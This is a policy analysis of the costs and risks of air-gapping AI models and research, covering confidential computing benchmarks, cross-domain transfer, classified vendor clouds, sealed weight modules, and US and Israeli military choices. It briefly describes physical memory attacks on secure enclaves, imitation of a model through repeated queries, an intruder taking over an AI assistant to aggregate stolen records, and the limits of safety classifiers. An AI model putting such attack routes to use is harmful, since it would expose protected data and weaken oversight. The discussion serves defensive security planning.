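Protecting a model's weights does not protect the ideas behind them. Someone who steals a better training method gains more than the use of one model, because they can improve every model they build afterward. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to cover such methods. It draws on consultations with 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in person in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 routes of attack and describes five levels of protection for ideas, parallel to the five for weights.

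A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, so a limit on outgoing data can't stop it from leaking. An employee can reveal it in a conversation or a conference talk, or after moving to another company. The main defense is to divide research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels to impose little burden, since they are mostly good security practice. Staff would begin to notice the third level, which bans personal devices for AI research and blocks removable drives. At the fourth level, researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, would face strict rules on foreign travel, and would have their publications reviewed.

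At the fifth level, researchers could not work on protected ideas remotely, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The measures also include living quarters on site. These restrictions might make it harder to hire and keep good researchers, who could take jobs at companies with fewer rules.

Compartments make it slower to combine ideas. A researcher may improve the training data without knowing that another team's change to the model has made the improvement unnecessary. Two teams may also repeat the same failed experiment because neither can see the other's results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognize that the ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially difficult for AI research, which often draws on several areas at once.

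Compartments would also make a company's internal AI tools less useful. An assistant that can read all of the company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. The company could give each compartment a separate assistant, but each would have access to less information and could not point out connections between different teams' work.

The experts in this study generally accepted that security was needed and that strong protection would have high costs, whichever of the two they stressed. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's ideas was worth the disruption. This agreement is better evidence of a substantial cost than the 2024 interviews, in which estimates of the costs varied widely. But it is still the opinion of 20 people, and it doesn't show whether a project would take 10% longer or twice as long.

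### How a slowdown would add up

The total slowdown depends on how much of the work isolation affects. If a share f of a project takes k times as long and the rest is unchanged, the whole project takes 1 − f + fk times as long. If tasks inside a Weight Enclave take three times as long, a project takes 10% longer when those tasks make up 5% of it and 40% longer when they make up 20%. Two experts could therefore agree about how slow the Enclave is but disagree about the total slowdown because they have different expectations of how often researchers will need it.

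Even a modest slowdown in research could leave a company needing much more computing power to keep up with rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A company whose research took 40% longer would make about 71% of a year's progress in a year, for a gain of about 2.2-fold. After that year, it would need about 37% more computing power to match a rival that hadn't slowed down. With a 10% slowdown, it would need about 10% more.

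This calculation probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that all of the company's progress comes from inside the company. An isolated company could still bring in published research, so the progress that depends on it would continue with only a short delay for screening. The historical rate may also be a poor guide to future progress, especially if AI agents speed up the search for better methods.

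Isolation would slow a company's research, but it might still increase the company's lead over a competitor that steals every new method, because such a competitor can otherwise stay close behind without doing the research. Against a competitor that does its own research, the slowdown would reduce the lead.

The case for isolation also depends on how long an idea stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may keep their value for years. Strict isolation makes little sense for a method that rivals will soon discover independently. A company could reduce the burden by isolating only its longer-lasting ideas, but it would have to choose them before knowing how quickly rivals would make the same discoveries.

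## Measured costs of partial isolation

Instead of a full air gap or an open connection, an organization can encrypt a model while it runs on a connected machine, send files across the gap through approved equipment, or bring the vendor's staff inside. Each option restores something that isolation takes away but reopens a route that the gap had closed. The effects of encryption are the best measured, because researchers have run the same models with and without it.

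### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data and weights encrypted except inside the processor that uses them. Before the owner of the weights releases the decryption key, the hardware must produce a signed record of the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the record is correct, the machine receives the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected area. The data center's staff can then operate the machine without being able to read the weights or the customers' questions.

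With this protection, a government office could run a vendor's newest model in a large shared cloud and use extra chips in a crisis. An AI company could keep selling its best model over the internet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda informed by more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, adds that a company could run its private weights on hardware it doesn't own. An agency with an air gap might therefore get a closed model that the developer would otherwise refuse to hand over.

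Machines in a shared cloud stay connected to a network, so an attacker can still reach them and look for flaws in the protected software. An air gap would make this much harder.

### How much speed encryption costs

Confidential computing slows a model down but doesn't change its weights, so its answers should be as good as before. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, changing only whether the protection was on. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

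Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's Anonym, tested two smaller models on a single older chip in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured the same type of chip in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

The table shows how much less text each system produced per second and how many more chips an operator would need to make up the difference.

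| Test | Output lost | Extra chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| One B200, corrected software | About 1% | About 1% |
| Eight B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | 17% |
| Eight B200s, inputs of about 32,000 tokens | None measurable | None |
| One H100, Mistral-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 15% | 18% |
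| One H100, Qwen3-30B (Wang and colleagues) | 17.5% | 21% |
| One H100 (Chrapek and colleagues) | 4–8% | 4–9% |

The wide range comes from how the chips communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that calculations inside the AI chip run at almost full speed, but every instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the main processor sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions.

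Standard software also loses time in confidential mode because the AI chip must wait while the software copies each new token back to the main processor. Normally the chip starts its next step during the copying. Moving the copying to a separate process removed nearly all of this loss on one chip. An agency that tried confidential computing with unmodified software could therefore conclude that it reduces capacity by a third, when most of that loss is avoidable.

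Software can't eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between AI chips. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads a question and lighter while it writes the answer, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. A service that sorts messages into categories would slow down more than one that drafts reports. Splitting a model across fewer chips reduces the slowdown. With four chips instead of eight, the slowdown on long answers fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the system still produced 94% as much text as it did with eight.

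Users may notice the delay more than the lost output. Wang and colleagues found that, at a steady rate of requests, protection increased the wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. When they kept 32 Qwen requests running at once, only the protected system had reached its limit, and the typical wait was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. They advise operators to start with 15–25% spare capacity and then measure their own workload.

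Training slows down more than well-tuned inference. On eight B200 GPUs, each training step took 13% longer for a conventional model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With lower-precision numbers, the conventional model's steps took 24% longer. A 13% slowdown would extend a ten-week training run to more than eleven weeks.

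A frontier training run would probably lose more, because it needs many machines. Confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between AI chips in different machines, so their data has to pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that loss. Confidential mode also disables detailed timing tools on the chips, because their readings could leak secrets, so engineers would have more trouble working out why a run is slow.

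### What current chips leave exposed

Current chips do not give an AI company enough protection against the strongest states. Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft SL5 standard that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, rely on the main processor's protection to isolate their memory and verify their code. If an attacker defeats the main processor, the AI chip's own protection may fail too. This is a concern because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an AMD server processor.

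Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that researchers disclosed in 2025. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address the same way, so an attacker who watches for repeats can work out secrets. Preventing this requires changing the processor hardware.

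An attacker needs physical access to the machine to insert the device, so a guarded data center is safer than a server in an ordinary office. But a bribed technician could have that access. For a company that fears a foreign state, confidential computing supplements guards and vetting but can't replace them.

Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to extract data, even if each is harmless alone. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that checks the sequence of operations without relying on the main processor. A company that wants such features has to approach chip makers during chip design, because the hardware takes years to develop.

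### Carrying models and documents across the gap

One-way links can bring in new models, documents and patches without giving stolen data a way out. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent* advertises equipment that transfers up to 10 or 100 gigabits a second. At 10 gigabits a second, the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3 would take about 19 minutes to transfer.

Officials may not have approved the fastest equipment, however. An older specification sheet from BAE Systems describes a one-way link that runs at up to 10 gigabits a second, but lists US approval only for the 100-megabit and 1-gigabit versions. Transferring the same model would take 31 hours at 100 megabits a second and about three hours at 1 gigabit.

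Cross-domain solutions, which check data as it passes between networks, can restore more because some work in both directions. In the Defense Department presentation *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Adam (2024) distinguishes transfer systems from access systems. Transfer systems move files between networks and filter them for malicious content and for secrets that shouldn't leave. Access systems only let an analyst use another network, by sending keystrokes and mouse movements to a computer on a less secret network and returning a picture of its screen.

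An access system could let an analyst at a classified desk use a current chatbot with web search, if the less secret network offers one. The chatbot still couldn't read classified files, and the analyst could leak a secret by typing it into a question. According to Adam, this type is the most widely deployed, partly because it reduces the number of computers on people's desks.

Approving new cross-domain equipment can take months or years. The sponsors first have to agree on the design, which is usually the longest phase. Laboratory testing then takes six to nine months, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*. Afterward, testers examine the equipment again at the site where it will run. Owl sells this equipment and advises customers on approval, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty.

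An office that can use existing approved equipment usually skips most of these steps. Adam reports a strong push toward shared services, some run by cloud companies, because separate installations cost more to secure and maintain over time.

In June 2025, DISA announced approval of an Amazon system that moves data between its level 5 and level 6 software development environments (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). Before that, developers had often burned files onto CDs by hand. This works for a small patch, but a 400-gigabyte model would fill nearly 600 CDs. Mohseni says the new process is faster but doesn't give a speed.

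The Nextgov opinion piece *Bridging the gap* (2025) proposes using similar equipment to bring in outside training data and connect users to AI tools on other networks. Agents could benefit most, since an automatic transfer could bring in a missing software package the same day.

A permanent link also makes frequent imports practical, which can reduce the lag behind public models even if each review takes as long as before. Hostile files can enter through the same link, and a two-way link could also let an intruder send secrets out.

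### Clouds run by a vendor's cleared staff

A vendor can maintain a system that has no internet link if its staff have security clearances and work inside the classified cloud. They can install a patch, replace a failed machine or examine the secret document that made a model fail.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement with the Pentagon in which the company's models run only in the cloud and OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around them. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The arrangement could restore some of the feedback that isolation cuts off.

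Anthropic had much less control over Claude on military networks. It could supply updates only with approval from the government and the cloud provider, and it could not see users' prompts, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company no longer had access to Claude once the Defense Department had deployed it. Anthropic made these claims in court while fighting its designation as a supply chain risk, so it had an interest in stressing how little control it had.

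A vendor's involvement brings back the risk that the vendor will interfere with the system. In the dispute, the government argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by cutting off Claude or sending harmful updates. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's control of its safety software seems to give it more opportunity for such interference, unless officials must also approve updates to that software. A vendor's cleared employees could also be spies, though the government can vet them as it does its own.

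The main costs of such a cloud are buildings, machines and cleared staff, and a vendor has to pay for much of this before its first model arrives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces part of Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon to a partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies that began in 2013. Once a classified cloud exists, a vendor can add models quickly, as Microsoft's 35-day wait for GPT-5.2 showed. A developer without its own cloud can avoid most of the construction cost by using another company's, but it then depends on that company for maintenance.

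### Sealed modules for weights

A sealed module would let a company serve customers over the internet without putting the model's weights on an ordinary computer. Gekker and colleagues propose a device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. The device takes in questions and returns answers, and its hardware has no command for reading or copying the weights.

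The design has no operating system and accepts only the few instructions that inference needs. It stores the weights in write-once memory and keeps questions and answers in a separate area. Fixed connections between the two prevent weights from reaching the output. A circuit watches for invalid operations, and the case could erase its contents if somebody tried to open it.

The module would be of little use for research, because a device built only for inference can't train a model, and interpretability researchers couldn't look inside it. A chip designed around today's transformer models might also be useless for a future model with a different structure.

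Such modules are still a proposal, and nobody has a complete device to test. Gekker and colleagues suggest a performance loss below 10% as a target. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and consider the full module "likely several years away from production readiness". Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, the tamper-resistant case alone might be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. The group behind the draft SL5 standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the module could easily arrive too late.

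A finished module would still allow one kind of theft, in which a rival could ask the model many questions and train an imitation on its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise to its outputs and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Hiding the reasoning and adding noise would also give honest customers less information and perhaps slightly worse answers. A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow imitation, but it would also limit sales.

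### The options side by side

| Arrangement | Known cost | What it restores | Threat it lets back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 1–3% of output when well tuned, up to 39% with standard software; training steps 11–24% longer | Shared clouds, the newest models, sales to customers | Network attacks, flaws in the main processor, physical tampering |
| One-way link | Minutes to about a day per large model, plus review | Current models, documents and patches | Hostile files |
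| Cross-domain transfer | Six to nine months of laboratory tests for new equipment, plus design and site tests | The same imports, plus sending results out | Hostile files and leaked secrets |
| Cross-domain access | Similar approval for new equipment | Web search and connected chatbots at a classified desk | Secrets typed into the wrong network |
| Vendor-staffed classified cloud | Years of investment; then 35 days for a new model in the fastest dated case | Repairs, updates and some feedback | Disloyal staff and interference by the vendor |
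| Sealed weight module | Target below 10% of performance; several years from use | Sales of a protected model over the internet | Imitation of the model from its answers |

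## Whether governments have chosen connection over isolation

A government has chosen connection over isolation if it moved work from an isolated system to a connected one because the isolated system was too weak, too old or too short of computing power. A new connected chatbot for unclassified work doesn't count, since that work was never isolated, and neither does a move made to save money.

A government whose isolated AI is poor can also improve it while keeping the air gap, by paying to bring in better models and more machines or by loosening the approval rules so that models arrive sooner. Looser rules leave the network isolated but let less-tested software onto it. The main US policy documents of 2026 call for both approaches. The best-documented case of data moving out to connected systems comes from Israel.

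### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 9 policy memo that his department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for vendors to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. He also made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models, so a company with the best model could lose to one that delivers a weaker model on time.

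The target appears to cover classified networks. Hegseth wants rapid updates throughout the department and leading models on GenAI.mil at all classification levels, although the portal so far stops at level 5. He promised more computing power and called for technical standards for new secure data centers, but he did not tell anyone to move secret work onto a connected system.

There is little sign yet that the 30-day target has sped up deliveries. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds 35 days after its public release, but 29 of those days had passed before Hegseth issued the memo. ChatGPT took far longer than 30 days to reach GenAI.mil, which has no air gap.

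Hegseth also listed authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and contracting among the things that block progress, and he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memo doesn't specify which security rules the board may waive. Waiving a duplicate form would not make a network less secure, but waiving a scan of incoming files could let an attacker in by the same route as Stuxnet.

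Hegseth also wants offices to accept each other's ATOs, a practice called reciprocity, which could save time with less risk. If two offices each needed 60 days to review the same model, one after the other, reciprocity would save the second office 60 days, and the model would still get one full review. The danger is that the second office may hold different data or connect the model to software the first reviewers never considered.

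In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either. If he meant "alignment" as AI researchers do, he was accepting models that sometimes do things nobody wanted. But the sentence comes from a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant that offices should go ahead before they all agree.

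The memo does promote data sharing, but within the government. The AI office may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, if the release follows security guidelines. An office that refuses one of the AI office's requests has seven days to justify the refusal. Giving a model more files to search will let it answer more questions, but may also let a disloyal employee find more to steal, even without an internet connection.

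### Memorandum 11 and the May agreements

On June 5, President Trump issued a broader order that also covered the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them and the Pentagon 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Trump described the aim as "closing the capability gap" between the public and national security staff.

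Trump's statement is a clear official admission that government users have had weaker AI than the public. It is less useful as evidence about air gaps, because he blamed the difference on bureaucracy and reliance on single vendors. He did not mention isolation as a cause or say how large the difference was.

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that the agencies adopt frontier AI too slowly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the order a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

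Trump also ordered measures that would strengthen isolated AI. He gave officials 90 days to plan better access to computing power, including new AI facilities with high security requirements. Those facilities depend on money from Congress, so the order doesn't guarantee they will be built. Where security rules out a commercial product, agencies may customize one or build their own. He also ordered standard methods for testing AI and a baseline of security practices.

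The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced on May 1 that eight companies had agreed to provide resources for running their AI on the department's level 6 and level 7 networks. This is the clearest case of bringing models onto classified networks. Some of the companies had not finished negotiating their contracts, Breaking Defense reported, and the department gave no delivery dates or prices. The department also wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor after its dispute with Anthropic, so the agreements were only partly a response to weak or outdated models.

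| US measure | Kind of response | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day target for new models | Bring the model inside | Less time for testing |
| Barrier Removal Board | Loosen the rules | Skipping a check that mattered |
| Accepting another office's ATO | Loosen the rules | A review that doesn't fit the second network |
| Wider data access for cleared users | Move data, but only within government | More for an insider to steal |
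| Faster purchasing under Memorandum 11 | Loosen the rules | Less scrutiny of vendors |
| High-security computing facilities | Bring the model inside | Mainly a financial one |
| Agreements with eight companies | Bring the model inside | More outside software and staff to vet |

None of these measures moves classified work to a connected system. Hegseth's memo and Trump's order both have classified annexes, which could order such a move. But the government would have little reason to put eight companies' models on isolated networks if it planned to stop using those networks.

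Some intelligence agencies may get models before the public does. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, which was not yet publicly available, despite the administration's effort to ban the company from government work. Trump has also signed an order encouraging developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release, according to Government Executive. If officials could complete their installation checks during that review, an isolated network could have a new model on the day it became public.

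### The Israeli army's turn to commercial clouds

The Israeli army is the closest example of a government body choosing connection because its isolated systems were inadequate. The main account is Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The reporters obtained a recording of a July 2024 lecture by Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that processes data for the whole army.

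Dembinsky said the army had been running an "operational cloud" on its own servers, with programs for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. When the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, a surge of new users overloaded the system. The army switched on all its spare servers and set up another data center, but still needed more capacity. It then decided to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy storage and computing power immediately. Dembinsky called the companies' AI the most important advantage.

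This is strong evidence about the motive, because the officer responsible described it to an audience of military and industry staff. It is weaker evidence that the army moved secret work to the companies' public clouds, because Dembinsky did not say which services the army had bought. The army told the reporters that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to those public clouds.

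The reporters found that the army kept some intelligence from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers. But their sources said the army had been using that system since at least the end of 2022, so the wartime overload can't be why the army started using it. A separate intelligence system crashed when the number of users rose thirtyfold. The army considered moving it to a public cloud, but it's unclear from the article whether it did.

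The army's servers could not hold billions of audio recordings, according to intelligence sources, so it stored them in a commercial cloud. The army could therefore have chosen connection without moving much existing work. If it had never been able to do this work in isolation, a search limited to work that moved from isolated to connected systems would miss this case. The case still shows a military accepting a connected system because its isolated one had too little capacity.

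The quality of commercial AI mattered too. One intelligence source recalled superiors arguing that the cloud companies already had good speech-to-text software, so the army had no reason to develop its own. Another asked whether it was safe to send the army's information to an outside company, and was told that the risk was "dwarfed by the value of using it". This is a direct statement of the tradeoff, though it comes secondhand from an anonymous source.

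+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that the Israeli army's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services rose sevenfold in October 2023 compared with the month before the war, and was 64 times higher by March 2024. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) puts the increase by that March at nearly 200 times, but from a different starting point.

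Most of this growth may have come from the war. About half of the use was translation, and an army at war has far more to translate. The army had also only begun buying GPT-4 in August 2023, so its use started from a low level.

About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, so the army was bringing commercial AI into its isolated networks while moving other work outside them. The records don't show whether it used GPT-4 on air-gapped or connected systems.

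Some work used both the army's private systems and Amazon's cloud, and one source described having a screen for each. Intelligence officers requested data from the commercial cloud and then sent it to a closed military network. Most of the surveillance data could stay in the cloud while the most sensitive operations remained isolated.

Israel also planned an air-gapped cloud called Sirius, built on a large commercial provider's technology and reserved for the army and Defense Ministry. The Israeli press reported the plan in 2021, but nobody had signed a contract by August 2024. If Sirius had been ready when the war began, it might have handled some of the extra load, but the ministry would have had to pay in advance for machines that sat idle most of the time.

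The United States, by contrast, has had a commercial cloud for top secret work since 2014, which may explain much of the difference between the two countries. A government that already has an isolated cloud can add models and machines to it when demand rises, while a government without one may have to use public clouds to meet that demand in time.

Smaller governments may now have an easier choice. Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, reported in October that Microsoft's new tools for controlling AI workloads also support disconnected sites. The disconnected versions may be less capable than the public ones. Col. Assaf Navot, a former Israeli army technology official who now works for a company that moves military units to the cloud, said services brought into the army's closed networks can't do everything they do outside, but still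 allow "crazy progress".

### Commercial AI without approval

Officials could also choose connection themselves by putting government work into a public chatbot their agency has not approved. Very little public evidence shows how often they do this. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems had a strong incentive to do so, but the remark does not show that anyone broke the rules.

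An air gap makes unapproved chatbot use harder because someone at a classified terminal can't paste a document into a website. They would have to retype it elsewhere or carry out a copy, and either would be a serious security violation. Most unapproved use therefore probably involves unclassified work. An official who leaves GenAI.mil for a public chatbot is switching from one connected system to another, so the switch is weak evidence of how much capability is lost through isolation.

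GenAI.mil could reduce the temptation to use outside chatbots. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users in the portal's first five months, but many of them may never have used an outside chatbot for work. The department could measure the effect by comparing visits to public chatbots from its unclassified networks before and after the portal opened, though this would miss people using their own phones.

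### Data that connected systems expose

In late November 2026, hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026) warned in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that the breach could endanger a great deal of tactical, personnel and logistics data. The Air Force also uses the platform to keep maintenance records and track weapons, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026).

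The hackers did not reach any classified or mission-critical systems, according to *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. This is weak evidence that isolation works. Inquisitr attributes the claim about classified systems to a single source, the Pentagon did not confirm the breach, and it was unclear who the hackers were or what they were looking for.

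The reports don't link the breach to AI. But AI tools with access to many separate collections of files can make a breach of a connected system more damaging. Thousands of maintenance records together could reveal which aircraft can't fly, even if a thief might learn little from a single record. An intruder who took over an AI assistant could ask it to combine and analyze the records.

### Losing access to a model

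Users of a connected system can also lose it suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again 19 days later. An air-gapped copy would have kept working, although the government could still have ordered its users to stop.

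A vendor can also cut off a government's access to connected services. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli army unit was storing recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Fifty days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had shut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

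By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center. It appears to have done so within days of the Guardian's report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon.

Leaving commercial clouds altogether would have been harder for the Israeli army than replacing one company with another. Col. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing until 2023, called returning to the army's own servers "almost impossible" because the army would have to delete so much data to make the rest fit.

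A cutoff would do more damage if soldiers used the service in combat. The Israel Democracy Institute warns that brigades could lose the ability to coordinate if a company disabled AI used for targeting or logistics. It adds that Israel's main government cloud contract, Nimbus, offers limited protection. The data centers are in Israel, but Google and Amazon supply the technology and set rules for acceptable use.

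Isolation made the Pentagon's break with Anthropic less disruptive. Anthropic said it could not switch off Claude on the classified networks, so the department had months to move its work to other models. A customer using Claude over the internet might have had only days.

Trump tried to give the government similar protection by contract. Under Memorandum 11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a model they depend on, or change it significantly, without official approval. A contract would let the government sue a vendor that broke this rule, but a copy of the weights on the government's own machines would keep working in the meantime. The difference matters more for a foreign government using American models, because Washington could order a company to stop the service regardless of the contract.

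### What developers can see

The same independence makes it harder for a developer to notice that a government is misusing its model. In the Israeli case, connection helped Microsoft only a little. Smith said the company did not read the army's files because it respects customers' privacy. It reviewed its own financial records, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report about the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

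If the army had kept the recordings on its own isolated machines, Microsoft would have had fewer records to examine and no service to shut off. A whistleblower could still have alerted the press. Connection therefore gives a developer some extra power to stop misuse, but a promise not to read customers' data limits that power.

Anthropic could not see military users' prompts, so it had to rely on its contract terms and on whatever it had trained Claude to refuse. If the military had broken those terms on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from an official or a journalist.

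OpenAI has tried to keep more control. It said it would not give the Pentagon models that lack safety training or put its models on devices in the field, where they might run autonomous weapons. It also planned to run classifiers, smaller programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that the agreement also rules out domestic surveillance of Americans and using AI to make high-stakes decisions automatically. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

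Classifiers can catch an obviously forbidden request, but they can't always predict what the user will do with the answer. An analyst who asks for a summary of phone records may or may not have legal authority to hold them, and the request could be identical in both cases. OpenAI's cleared employees might notice a suspicious pattern, provided the government lets them see enough of the traffic.

OpenAI's promise may also conflict with later policy. The company said it kept "full discretion" over its safety system. Three months later, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no vendor could significantly change a military AI system without approval. If a new classifier began to block a type of request soldiers had been making, officials could argue that OpenAI needed approval first, which might delay an urgent safety fix.

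In his memo, Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts by July 2026 and to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" but requires the use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". How much protection that phrase gives depends on who decides what the protocols require.

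Google's position on safeguards in classified use is much less clear. In its announcement covering all eight companies, the War Department promises only "lawful operational use" and does not describe any company's safeguards.

Connection is usually riskier for the government's data because it gives outside attackers a path to it. But an isolated model can be riskier for the people a government might watch or attack, since fewer outsiders can find out how it is used or stop it. A classified cloud with the developer's cleared staff inside reduces both risks, but only if those staff can see how the model is actually used and act on what they see.

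### How much speed is worth

The argument for speed is that a military that adopts AI slowly could face a rival with much better AI. Trump warned in his order that competitors kept deploying military AI while American agencies waited. Hegseth said that new models are becoming "smarter and more robust". If he is right, delay leaves soldiers with a model that makes more mistakes. Delay can also keep a known flaw in use.

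Advocates of caution worry about irreversible mistakes, such as an attack on the wrong building. Outside researchers can't test a model on a classified network, and the public may never hear about its errors. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, raises concerns about misuse and about how little Congress and the public learn about the military's use of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump's order gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

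An agency that waits a month to install a new model can also learn about its faults from the millions of people who start finding them after its release. If the agency installs the model on release day, it has to find those faults itself, perhaps during an operation.

The benefit of shortening a wait depends on how long it already is. At METR's doubling time of four months, cutting a wait from 415 days to 30 would give an isolated agent a time horizon about nine times as long. Adding two weeks of testing to a 30-day wait would shorten its horizon by only about 8%. The need for speed is therefore a very strong argument for eliminating year-long delays, but a much weaker one for skipping a few more weeks of testing on a model that will help choose targets.

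Whether those weeks are worthwhile depends on how often reviewers find a serious fault, and there seems to be no public record of that. An agency could let analysts summarize documents with a new model after 30 days but keep the model away from weapons and autonomous tasks until longer tests were complete. Until then, the old model could do that more dangerous work, since its users already know many of its mistakes.

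## Whether AI companies have put off isolation to stay competitive

A company that isolates its research before its rivals do risks losing its lead. Suppose security measures cut its rate of progress by a fraction s, while a rival progresses at the company's old pace. After T months, the company has lost s × T months of progress. If it started L months ahead, the rival catches up after L/s months.

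A 10% cut lasting 24 months sets the company back 2.4 months. Whether it can accept that delay depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table shows how long leads of about that size would last.

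| Share of progress lost | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 29% (research takes 40% longer) | 10.5 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 50% (research takes twice as long) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A company three months ahead of its closest rival would still be slightly ahead after two years with a 10% slowdown, but would be behind within a year with a 29% slowdown. Nobody has measured the slowdown, so a company can't tell which row applies to it. Moving onto an isolated network could also stop work for a while. A one-month stop at the start would raise the two-year loss in the 10% case to 3.3 months, enough to put the company behind.

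### Slower rivals and successful thieves

In the model, the rival doesn't slow down. If security also slows the rival's progress by 6%, a company that loses 10% of its own progress falls back by only about one month in two years. If both lose 10%, neither gains on the other. A company's fear of isolation therefore depends largely on what it expects its competitors to do.

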